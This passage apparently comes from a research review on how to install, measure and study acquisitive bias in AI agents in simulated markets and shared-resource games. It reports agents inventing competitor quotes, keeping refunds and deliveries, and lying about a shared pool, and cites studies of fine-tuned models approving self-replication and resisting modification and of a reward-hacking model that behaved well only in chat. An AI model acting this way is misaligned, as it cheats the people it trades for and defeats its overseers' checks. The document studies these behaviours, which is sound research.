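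Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on a given model behaved differently in the mixed world than among copies of themselves. They suggest that crime may have levelled off because the group developed restraint, but deaths may also have left fewer agents to commit crimes. If an agent's conduct does depend on the agents around it, an acquisitive bias measured in one population may not carry over to another.

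### What a change of model changes

None of these comparisons can separate bias from skill, because models differ both in their dispositions and in their ability to negotiate, plan, remember and notice a scam. As in the growth model, their balances reflect only the sum of bias and skill. Testing more models doesn't help, because each one adds a single measurement but two unknowns, its bias and its skill.

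The apparent effect of a bias can even have the wrong sign. Suppose withholding refunds adds $500 to any model's balance. A skilful model pays every refund and ends with $12,000. A less skilful model would end with $10,000 if it paid every refund, but it withholds them and ends with $10,500. Comparing the two would suggest that withholding refunds costs a model $1,500.

Subtracting each model's Vending-Bench score would be a poor way to control for skill, because a discount that an agent obtained with an invented quote raises its score as much as one it obtained by patient bargaining. The subtraction would therefore remove some of the bias along with the skill. Comparing successive versions of one model would not solve the problem either, because developers can change many things between versions, as the simultaneous changes in Opus 4.8's conduct and competence suggest.

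The instruction to maximise is also a problem because, without a limit, no balance can exceed what the task calls for. An agent that ignores refund requests may just be doing what the owner asked. Ignoring them may still be wrong, and price-fixing may be illegal, but neither is evidence that the agent is biased towards acquiring more than its task requires.

Restraint is easier to interpret when a model has been told to make as much money as possible. When Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, something outweighed that goal, whether scruples, fear of punishment or doubt that a cartel would be profitable. Reading the model's reasoning can help distinguish these motives. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 usually declined unethical actions because it feared the consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 appealed to ethics and integrity. A test with this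 instruction can show which methods a model avoids, but not how much the model would take without being told to maximise.

### Behaviours worth isolating

Model comparisons are still useful to someone who only needs to predict what will happen when one model replaces another. A city that let AI agents run its kiosks would care about the total effect on its residents, such as new agents taking a larger share of their money, whether it came from skill or bias. To choose a remedy, the city would need to know the cause, because training away an acquisitive bias would not remove an advantage that came from better negotiation.

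The comparisons also replace a vague worry about greed with specific actions that an experimenter can count, such as inventing a competitor's quote, keeping a delivery without paying for it, and supplying a rival only if it follows the supplier's retail prices. The agents came up with these tactics in an open-ended market, so an experimenter would not have needed to anticipate them to find them.

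Some of the experiments already include a better comparison, which keeps the model the same and changes something else. Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence about a game, Andon Labs lowered Opus 4.8's reasoning setting, and Chiu and colleagues changed the prompt. None of them was trying to install an acquisitive bias, but the same approach could. TechRepublic mentions a benchmark of AI managers in which explicitly telling models not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, so instructions can change at least some conduct of this kind.

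Withholding refunds would be a good behaviour to start with. The money comes from customers rather than other AI agents, the ledger records the exact amount, and ignoring a complaint takes hardly any skill. An experimenter could tell one model to pay all valid refunds, give some copies of it a slight reluctance to part with money, and measure the share of owed refunds that those copies kept.

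## Giving an agent a mild acquisitive bias and checking it

To make some copies of a model slightly reluctant to part with money, an experimenter can ask for this in the prompt, show the model worked examples, alter its internal activity while it runs (steering), or train it further (fine-tuning). Every copy starts from the same model, but each method can also change how hard or how well the agent works, which affects its earnings too.

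### Four ways to install a disposition

The easiest method is a persona, a description in the prompt such as "you like to hold on to a little more than you need". It works with any model, including closed ones. Project Deal, a market for real goods, used similar prompts to tell some agents to bargain aggressively. The strength of the bias depends entirely on the wording, and a word like "greedy" may also make an agent plan further ahead or trust others less. Chiu and colleagues' prompts about planning raised an agent's market share by half without mentioning greed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) notes another weakness, that a persona stops working once the prompt is gone.

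Worked examples show the model earlier decisions, and the experimenter sets the dose by choosing what share of them are acquisitive. The model may not respond to the dose, however. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as though the model had given the advice, then asked whether it would turn down resources and influence that its task did not need. Its answers stayed within one percentage point of those it gave after 100 exchanges of correct advice. But it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered, compared with none after the correct advice, because it kept reasoning until it ran out of space. An experiment on bias needs examples that change the model's disposition without making it worse at finishing its work, and examples about money might have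 done this better.

Steering needs access to the model's internals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* illustrates the usual construction with a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. That 2026 study records the model's internal activity once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and takes the difference. Averaging over 250 such pairs gives a direction *v* that stands for impatience. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of it to the activity *a*:

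*a*′ = *a* + β*v*

The dose β can be any number. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a direction for altruism and gave the model $100 to share with a stranger. It gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 at β = 3. Negative doses made it slightly more self-interested down to β = −2, but beyond that its gifts grew again. An experimenter should therefore build a direction from examples of acquisitive conduct instead of reversing one for generosity. At large positive or negative doses, the model's choices stopped matching its stated reasons, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

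Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the disposition doesn't depend on a prompt. The dose can be the amount of training or the share of training examples that carry the disposition, but the disposition often doesn't strengthen steadily as the dose increases. Dhoot and colleagues wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in the prompt. The two Gemma models hardly changed for about the first two million tokens of training and then changed sharply, while the two Qwen models improved early and levelled off.

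In that experiment, the models' general knowledge and stated interest in wealth barely changed, but all four became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. In an agent economy, this could make an agent save less, partly cancelling an acquisitive bias. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that some models, after fine-tuning on descriptions of themselves, became more likely to reject modifications to themselves and to approve of self-replication. Training an agent to think "I keep what I earn" might also change behavior that has nothing to do with money.

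Fine-tuning can have side effects even when the training data are harmless. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing anywhere from none to all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The copy trained only on correct answers ran out of space at least once on 30% of the test questions, while the original model almost never did. In a market, an agent with that problem would miss some of its turns. A biased copy should therefore be compared with a placebo, a copy given the same amount of training on neutral material. For the other methods, the placebo is a neutral persona of similar length or an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

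### How finely prompts and steering set the dose

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with two kinds of steering on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. In its lottery, each of 40 agents chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A risk-neutral agent switches to the gamble when the prize passes 100 tokens. A lower switching point means more willingness to take risks.

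The first kind of steering used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can label. Fan and colleagues found two features related to risk. The second kind used a probe, a simple classifier trained on past choices, to find the internal direction associated with gambling, and then shifted the model's activity in that direction.

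| Manipulation | Prize at which agents switched to the gamble |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 tokens |
| "Barely risky" persona | no visible change |
| "Slightly risky" persona | 20–25 |
| Worked examples with reasoning, from none to all of them risky | 97–101 throughout |
| Request to reason step by step | about 140 |
| Feature steering, moderate | gradual change from about 75 |
| Feature steering, stronger | 65–70 |
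| Probe steering | any chosen point from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 |

The word "barely" in the prompt had no effect on the agents, but changing it to "slightly" made them accept almost any gamble. Only steering produced a mild bias between these two results.

Prompts did better on other tasks. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Fan and colleagues varied the lowest offer that agents accepted from roughly 10 to 40 tokens by changing the mix of worked examples, and from 30 to 60 by using the probe. In a task of inventing uses for a brick, asking the model to reason first raised its creativity score by 1.52 points, while feature steering lowered it by 0.23. The best method therefore depends on the disposition, and nobody has run this comparison for acquisitiveness.

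The ultimatum game would also be a poor test of the bias. Fan and colleagues treat accepting a low offer as altruism, but a player who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero. An agent that began accepting more low offers could therefore have become either more generous or more acquisitive.

### A greedy agent may only be a busy one

Precise control over steering strength is of little use if the steering changes the wrong behavior. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering directions for five traits in a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap tested them in 1,800 agent runs (50 scenarios under 36 conditions). The agent could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

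The autonomy direction worked well. At a dose of 2, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. At a dose of 5, the agent stopped using tools altogether. But the other directions also affected how readily the agent acted without asking, often more than they affected their intended traits. The effects below are in standard deviations, at a dose of 2.

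| Direction built for | Effect on its own trait | Effect on avoiding questions to the user | Effect on other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Steering towards persistence made the agent stop sooner, and steering towards deference made it defer less. Yap concludes that all five directions mainly shift one general disposition to act instead of asking. That description fits three of them, but the directions for persistence and risk-taking mostly stopped the agent's questions without replacing them with other actions, and Yap's measure counts an agent that does nothing as autonomous. Yap also cautions that all the measures come from tool calls, so richer measures might separate the traits better.

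The five directions were almost at right angles to one another inside the model, but their effects on behaviour overlapped. Showing that a "greed" direction differs geometrically from an "activity" direction therefore doesn't show that it affects only greed.

In most markets, an agent that does more earns more, because it restocks sooner and asks more suppliers for quotes. In the Pokhara town, where agents rarely changed a price, almost any push to act could have changed who became rich. If an experimenter steered half the agents towards "greed" and their collective share rose, the increase might come from extra activity rather than greed.

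Turning a disposition down can mislead in the same way, because it can also make the agent worse at the game. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) took agents trained by reinforcement learning to score points in text adventure games, and blended each agent's choice of action with that of a classifier that disfavoured harmful or power-seeking actions. With equal weight on the two, power-seeking fell from 64% above the level of a random player to 4% below it, but the average score also fell, from 29.7 points to 15.6. With all the weight on the classifier, the average score was 11.9, about the same as the random player's.

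### Checking skill and bias separately

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, draw the distinction that a check needs. Their benchmarks measure ability on tasks with one clear goal, such as setting the most profitable price. Their "litmus tests" measure tendency on tasks where goals conflict and no answer is simply correct. In one litmus test, a model assigns tasks to four workers for 30 rounds and has to weigh the company's revenue against equal pay, where full equality costs about 30% of revenue. Each litmus test gives three scores:

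- The litmus score places the model between the two goals.
- The competency score comes from the same task with only one goal at a time. A model that can't equalise pay when that is its sole aim hasn't chosen inequality.
- The reliability score shows whether the tendency is consistent. In the pay test, it is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus score across runs.

An agent's tendencies can vary independently of its ability. In a purchasing benchmark, newer reasoning models tried a wider range of plans than older ones, but the range a model tried had no clear relation to its score.

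For acquisitive bias, the skill check corresponds to the competency score. The experimenter tells biased and placebo copies to earn as much as they can by permitted means, and their earnings should match. The test market has to prevent the bias itself from raising earnings, because that would look like extra skill. If the biased agent keeps refunds, for example, the software should pay refunds automatically during this check.

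To show that two agents match, the experimenter should set a margin in advance and require the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them to fall inside it. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small, noisy test will give that result for almost any two agents. If earnings vary by 20% from run to run, shrinking the interval to ±1% takes about 2,200 runs per arm, so short, standardised tasks are more practical than a full simulated year.

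A gap in earnings between biased and placebo copies may also reflect effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did not fully use their abilities. They measured a block's height fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. If biased and placebo copies haggle equally well in isolation but not while running a shop, the manipulation has probably changed how hard they try. The manipulation still fails the skill check, because extra effort raises earnings whatever the motive.

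The bias check uses a task with a cap. For example, the owner needs $1,000 for a repair and tells the agent to gather exactly that much. Unlike a litmus test, this instruction leaves no conflict between goals for the agent to resolve, so any money beyond $1,000 is more than the task calls for. Placebo copies will overshoot a little through clumsiness, so the bias is how much more the biased copies gather than the placebo copies.

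The task should have two versions, because an inactive agent can look restrained. In the first, extra money takes work, and the agent exceeds the cap only if it keeps selling. In the second, extra money arrives without work, and the agent has to send it back. An acquisitive agent ends up with too much in both versions. An agent that is merely busy exceeds the cap in the first but promptly returns the money in the second. An idle agent stays under the cap in the first but fails to return the money in the second. The withheld refunds in Vending-Bench resemble the second version, so inactivity could explain some of them.

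The experimenter should check the bias by counting money rather than by judging what the agent says. When Sun and Zhang steered a model towards altruism in a game about compensating someone for a loss, another model's ratings of its altruism tripled, but the amount the steered model paid rose by only half.

The check also has to use the same reasoning setting as the market. When they answered directly, Kaplan's copies with 75% harmful training data turned down unneeded resources about 30 percentage points less often than the placebo. When they could reason first, the gap was about 1 point and could have been chance. In a separate test, 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences' worth, cut the gap from 21 points to 5. An experimenter who confirmed the bias with reasoning off and then ran the market with reasoning on might find no effect on the collective share and wrongly conclude that acquisitive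 bias is harmless.

Both checks need repeating at the end of a long run. By then, an agent may have condensed its instructions into a vague note, picked up habits from its trading partners, or become less skilful because its memory is cluttered. The retest should use a saved copy of each agent, with its accumulated memory, outside the market. If the bias has faded, the run tested a weaker bias than planned. If placebo copies have become acquisitive through contact with biased ones, the difference between the arms will understate the effect.

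### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter tries two ways of making a shopkeeping agent mildly acquisitive. One steers it towards keeping money, and the other tells it that it is an ambitious trader. Each arm has 400 runs of 30 days, and final balances in the skill check vary by about $300 from run to run. For simplicity, we assume that the steering and persona placebos give the same results.

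| | Placebo | Steered towards keeping money | "Ambitious trader" persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final balance when told to earn as much as possible | $3,000 | $3,015 | $3,420 |
| Beyond the $1,000 cap when extra money takes work | $30 | $130 | $210 |
| Beyond the cap when the agent has to return extra money | $40 | $145 | $15 |
| Actions per day | 20 | 20 | 33 |

The experimenter set a margin of $60, or 2%, for the skill check. The steered copies earn $15 more than the placebo, with a 90% interval from −$20 to +$50, so they pass. They also hold about $100 too much in both versions of the capped task, a mild bias of 10% of the target. The experimenter can use them in the market.

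The persona produces a busier agent rather than a more acquisitive one. An agent with the persona collects $180 more than one with the placebo when extra money takes work, but it fails the skill check by a wide margin and returns surplus money more reliably.

Using the persona anyway would add substantial growth that has nothing to do with greed. A balance 14% higher after 30 days corresponds to extra growth of about 0.0044 per day, nearly half of the 0.01 advantage in the growth model. The 2% margin allows a difference of only about 0.0007 per day. The persona could still serve as a control for activity. If the steered copies raised the AI agents' collective share and equally busy but unacquisitive copies did not, activity would be an unlikely explanation.

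### Installed bias and bias that arises in training

Even a manipulation that passes both checks shows only what would happen to the collective share if agents had this much acquisitive bias, not whether any ordinary model has it. To compare ordinary models with the manipulated agents, an experimenter can run the capped task on unmodified models, measure their excess relative to a script that stops at exactly $1,000, and see which dose of installed bias produces the same excess.

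The match may be superficial, because a bias that arises in training can come with other changes. Kaplan's fine-tuned models are a useful intermediate case, since nobody trained them to seek resources. With reasoning off, training Qwen on harmful medical advice cut the share of its answers that declined unneeded resources or influence from 88% to 45%. Training on reckless financial advice had a similar effect on another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. So a self-interested leaning can be a by-product of training on something else. But the medical training also made Qwen give harmful answers to more than half of new medical questions. An agent trained on reckless financial advice would probably trade badly and fail the skill check.

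A natural bias might also be more selective than an installed one. Steering pushes on the model at every step, whereas a bias from training may appear only in some kinds of work. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat for reward on coding tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. After further safety training, it looked well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A questionnaire could miss a bias of that kind even if it would appear in a market, which is another reason to run the capped task inside a working shop.

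An experimenter can test how much a bias's origin matters by installing it in two ways, such as steering and fine-tuning, and adjusting the doses until both give the same excess in the capped task. If the two populations then produce the same change in collective share, the excess is a good guide to what a bias does in a market, and it becomes more reasonable to apply the result to natural biases. If they don't, the capped task fails to capture some difference between the biases that affects collective share.

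The most direct test would be to remove the tendency from a model that already gathers too much, but this is harder than adding one. Sun and Zhang's negative steering was unreliable. Yap found a direction that predicted risk-taking almost as well as the autonomy direction predicted autonomy, yet steering along it did not make the agent act more boldly. A direction that predicts hoarding could likewise not cause it. Any attempt at removal would have to pass the same two checks. The excess should fall towards zero, and earnings under the instruction to maximise should stay the same.

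## Groups with selfish agents mixed in

Once some copies of a model have a verified bias, the next step is to put them in an economy with agents that lack it. Several teams have run a cruder form of this experiment, placing agents with a set disposition in a group and measuring the effect on the group. Most used a shared-resource game instead of a market.

### How a shared pool collapses

In a shared-resource game, several agents draw on one stock that regrows, as the ten fishing boats did, and that collapses if they leave too little. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, uses simple rules. Four agents share a pool of $120, and each normally takes up to $30 a round. The remainder doubles, up to a ceiling of $120, but if less than $12 remains the pool is gone for good. (Borah also pays each agent a quarter of the remainder every round, which the sums below leave out.)

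If each agent takes $15, they leave $60, which doubles to $120, and they can go on like this indefinitely. Now suppose one agent takes $18 and the other three stay at $15.

| Round | Pool at the start | Total taken | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $63 | $57 |
| 2 | $114 | $63 | $51 |
| 3 | $102 | $63 | $39 |
| 4 | $78 | $63 | $15 |
| 5 | $30 | all of it | nothing |

If one of the four agents takes $3 more than the others each round, it destroys the pool in the fifth round. By the end of round 4, the greedy agent has collected $72 and each of the others $60. If all four had shown restraint for twelve rounds, each would have collected $180.

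The result changes if the other three react. If each of them takes an eighth of whatever is in the pool and the greedy agent takes a fifth more than that, the pool shrinks by only 5% a round and still holds $68 at the start of round 12. An experimenter who recorded only whether the pool survived 12 rounds would see a collapse in the first case and no problem in the second, even though the greedy agent gets 29% of the takings in both, rather than an equal share of 25%.

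### One defector among four

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made one of the four agents in a group uncooperative. They used GovSim, a testbed in which language models discuss a shared resource and then decide how much to take, for up to 12 rounds. The uncooperative agent followed one of six patterns: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing first or panic buying.

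The greedy persona tells the agent to be "openly selfish", ignore sustainability and deplete the area as quickly as possible. It also contains a plan for every turn. In the top-rated plan, the agent takes 25 units a turn for five turns and then whatever is left, for an expected total of 145. In a restrained group of GPT models, each agent took an average of 10 units a turn.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Average take per agent, before and after |
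|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120 → 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120 → 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58 → 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51 → 23 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62 → 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 → 20 |

The "uncooperative" figures average all six patterns, of which the greedy and grab-first patterns ended the game soonest. Cooperative agents were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the result is stated in the paper's abstract without that limit. The Llama and Mistral groups often ran the resource down with no defector present, so the GPT rows give the clearest evidence that one agent's conduct can ruin a group.

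It is less clear whether the defector profited, because the paper reports the average take and the Gini coefficient but not the defector's own take. If the other three agents took equal amounts, the reported Gini of 0.3 for GPT-4.1-mini would mean that the defector got roughly 55% of the total, or about 105 units, and the others about 29 each. Each agent in the cooperative group got 120, so the defector would have ended up with less even though it took more than twice an equal share.

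The experiment also mixes selfishness with skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for the defector, rated them on payoff, persuasiveness and other criteria, and revised the chosen plan after every turn. The cooperative agents had no such help. In an ablation, a single plan without rating or revision left the group's overall health score at 51% of its normal level, while the full procedure reduced it to 16%. Much of the damage therefore came from good planning. Human annotators confirmed that the intended behaviour was present in 29 of 30 sampled runs, but a full manipulation check would also test whether the manipulation changed anything else, such as planning skill.

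One restrained agent has much less influence than one greedy agent, at least over a stock that anyone can empty. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five different recent models in one group. A single cooperative agent kept a shared river clean for everyone, though this left it worse off, but it could not stop the group from exhausting an orchard. Every team made up of copies of one model also exhausted the orchard, so mixing the models was not the cause.

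### Changing the share of selfish agents

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had ten agents fish a lake and varied whether none, half or all of them started out altruistic. Each agent began with a one-line personal strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". In each round the agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish someone, saw how well the others were doing, rewrote their own strategies and voted on a common rule. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models with both slow and fast regrowth of the fish, running each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds.

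The mix of agents explained surprisingly little of the variation in survival time, about 2% in each lake, and in the slow lake that could have been chance. The choice of model explained 6% in the slow lake and 28% in the fast one. Larger models lasted longer in the slow lake when they started out altruistic, but smaller models collapsed early however they started.

In the fast lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish. Altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to eat, and a run ended as soon as one agent starved. Short survival in this experiment can therefore result from too much restraint as well as too much greed.

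The weak effect may also be due more to how selfishness was installed than to selfishness itself. Agents rewrote their strategies every round, so the opening line was only a starting point, and a selfish agent could have become moderate by round 10. Gupta and colleagues also ran scripted agents, in which selfish groups did better in the fast lake and altruistic groups did better in the slow one. Those two types differed in both how much they fished and how readily they punished, and the paper's text and parameter list contradict each other on which type punished more.

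Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, kept agents' dispositions from drifting by fixing each strategy in advance. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a game, with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and then to turn the description into a program. The players in the games were therefore scripted agents written by language models, which made it practical to test 9,216 strategies in groups of up to 256.

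The three games lasted 20 rounds each:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps a unit or contributes it. Contributions double and everyone shares the result equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the players contribute.
- In the shared-pool game, each player takes either a modest amount or twice as much from a stock that regrows.

Willis and colleagues then varied the share of Selfish strategies. In the public goods game, groups of Claude or GPT strategies lost much of their total payoff once the Collective share fell to around 40%, while Gemini groups did well even when every member was Selfish. In the collective risk game, groups did best with roughly equal numbers of Selfish and Collective strategies. Contributions beyond the required half are wasted in that game, so adding some selfish agents to a group of cooperators raised the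 total payoff.

They also simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude for their assistants and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows where the population settled after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
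|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance groupings. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of cooperators, do very well and attract imitators, which practically never happens with groups of 64. But in the public goods game, the incentive also changes with group size. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64, so keeping the unit gains a player almost twice as much in the larger group. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse is due to group size alone, apart from the changed incentive.

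### Overuse without a selfish instruction

Borah's own experiment varied the agents' positions but not their dispositions. All four agents in a group were copies of one model, with prompts that encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. In the equal version, everyone chose at once. In the other versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who had the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left. In a final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

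Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of up to 12 rounds for each version. The share of runs in which the pool lasted to the end was 35% lower with a boss than in the equal version, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5's groups always survived under equal power and under a boss, but never under a king. The runs used the least random output setting, and some models gave nearly identical results every time, so their five runs may provide little more evidence than one.

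GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate quiz, so ignorance doesn't explain the collapses. As king, it took 96% of what the others had left in the pool, which lasted one round. In the equal version, the same model kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. An observer who saw only the king would have called the model greedy. In an agent economy, an agent that always moves last or has a higher spending limit could also look acquisitive because of that advantage, so the experimenter has to rotate such advantages among biased and unbiased agents.

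Agents trying to keep themselves running can also drain a shared pool. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told each of four copies of a model to keep its own electricity supply running and gave them a shared reserve to draw on. The prompt didn't mention selfishness, and the agents could not talk to one another. The experiment covered three model families, with ten runs per condition. The average reserve stayed healthy when demand was at or below the reserve's maximum regrowth rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three families overdrew the reserve, although the agents could have cut their demand.

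Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these runs with calculations of how purely self-interested users would play. When these users gave each round 95% of the previous round's weight, they preserved the reserve. At 90%, they drained it under scarcity, much as the language models did. The overuse therefore looks more like impatience than greed, since a patient, selfish agent would have protected the reserve to keep drawing on it.

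### When "honest" agents dispute more

The label in an agent's prompt does not reliably predict what the agent will do. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which 25 agents hire one another for jobs such as data analysis. After inspecting the work, the buyer pays between 50% and 100% of the agreed price, and a payment below 95% counts as a dispute. In the paper's first version, from April, which had one run per condition, agents instructed to be honest had more disputes than agents with adversarial instructions. The July version, with ten seeds per experiment, claims only that honest and collaborative instructions do not consistently reduce friction over payments.

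Disputes could increase even if the instruction worked, because an honest buyer who refuses to pay full price for bad work adds to them. In the ordinary version of the market, buyers disputed about 42% of jobs, and about 41% of the work scored below half marks. On average, buyers paid 59% of the price for work that failed completely and 98% for work that passed in full.

A better measure of dishonesty is underpayment for adequate work. Buyers underpaid 14% of adequate jobs, and these cases made up only about a fifth of all disputes. This measure would also suit a test of acquisitive bias, because a buyer who withholds payment for a failed job is not taking more than the task calls for.

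### Strong doses, missing owners and gains that do not grow

These experiments show that a few selfish agents, or even one, can change what happens to a whole group. They provide much less evidence about whether a slight bias would shift the AI agents' collective share.

| Study | Difference between agents | Who ended up with more | Whether gains produce further gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Greedy plan takes 25 units a turn, against about 10 | Gini coefficient only | No |
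| Gupta and colleagues | Opening strategy of taking as much as possible, or of restraint | Not reported | No, savings do not increase the catch |
| Willis and colleagues | Selfish strategies contribute 8–14% of the time in the public goods game, Collective ones 39–68% | Only indirectly, through which type users copy | Only through imitation |
| Borah | Same disposition, unequal power | Gini coefficient of payoffs | No |
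| Liu and colleagues | Prompt label of unknown strength | Gini coefficient of wealth | Partly, because the market copies its richest agent |

None of the studies gave agents a bias as mild as taking $18 instead of $15. Scaling their results down would be risky, since a bias one tenth as strong might do a tenth of the damage or none. Qian's populations jumped from one outcome to another when incentives crossed a threshold, and Willis and colleagues' public goods groups lost much of their payoff as the mix of agents changed over a fairly narrow range.

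The missing ownership figures are frustrating because Gupta and colleagues' program tracked every agent's wealth, so the half-and-half groups could have shown whether selfish agents finished richer than altruistic ones. Survival can hide a large transfer. GPT-4o's pool lasted to the end in every run with a king, which counts as a success, but in the run that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the final round and then took a large part of the pool. Borah's Gini figures do reflect such transfers. When Grok 4.1's king could lie, payoff equality fell by 75%, about as far as it can fall among four agents, so one agent must have ended up with nearly everything.

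The closest thing to compounding is the copying in Willis and colleagues' simulation. Under their rule, the odds that a user has the better-paid type grow each generation by roughly half the gap in payoffs, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.02 gives growth of about 1%, the same as the advantage of 0.01 in the growth model. Copying increases the number of users with selfish assistants, but no assistant carries its earnings into the next game. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) gave agents a reserve that carried over between periods, but the experiment granted every request in full, so no agent could gain at another's expense.

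In the shared-pool games, compounding works against the greedy agent because the stock grows only while it stays in the pool, and whatever the agent takes out stops growing. In a market, the agent can reinvest what it keeps, so it might prosper even if it would run out of fish when sharing a lake.

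## Markets with real money and real goods

The fish, songs and snack machines in the experiments above existed only in software, and nobody lost real money when an agent kept a refund. An agent might behave differently if it thought the money was real, and people with something to lose might be harder to exploit. A few AI agents have traded with real money, but nobody has yet given such agents a measured acquisitive bias.

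### Project Deal

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let copies of its model Claude trade its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for one agent and gave each volunteer a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat software without consulting the volunteers.

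Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest.

| Market | Agents | Did people exchange the goods? |
|---|---|---|
| A | All Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| B and C | Each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5 | No |
| D | All Opus 4.5 | No |

The volunteers learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four. In market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to hand over the goods.

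People with the stronger model, Opus, got better prices than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item across markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, on an average price of about $20. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 using Opus and $38 using Haiku. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

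With 186 deals among 69 people, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, the two price effects together were worth about $14 in a week, on a budget of $100.

### What the coin toss settles

Anthropic used a coin toss to decide who got Opus, the better negotiator, and who got Haiku, so the owner's goods and instructions can't explain the price gap. Vending-Bench has no equivalent. But Opus may differ from Haiku in disposition as well as skill, so the coin toss may not have randomised skill alone. The task also had no cap, so the extra $2.68 is not a sign of acquisitive bias.

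The experiment can't show a change in the AI agents' collective share either, because the agents owned nothing. Each dollar an Opus seller gained passed from one person to another. The closest thing to an exception is a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which an agent bought after a volunteer told it to buy itself a present for under $5. Anthropic now keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf. The purchase isn't evidence of acquisitiveness, because the volunteer ordered it.

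Opus users may also have gained partly at the expense of Haiku users. Anthropic counted 782 deals across the four markets, with 186 in the all-Opus market A and an average of about 199 in the other three. Giving everyone the stronger model did not produce more trade there, so the two additional deals per Opus user in the mixed markets probably included some that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

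Neither mixed market was real, so nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent. The comparison also covers only two markets, and each agent's prices depended partly on the other agents present.

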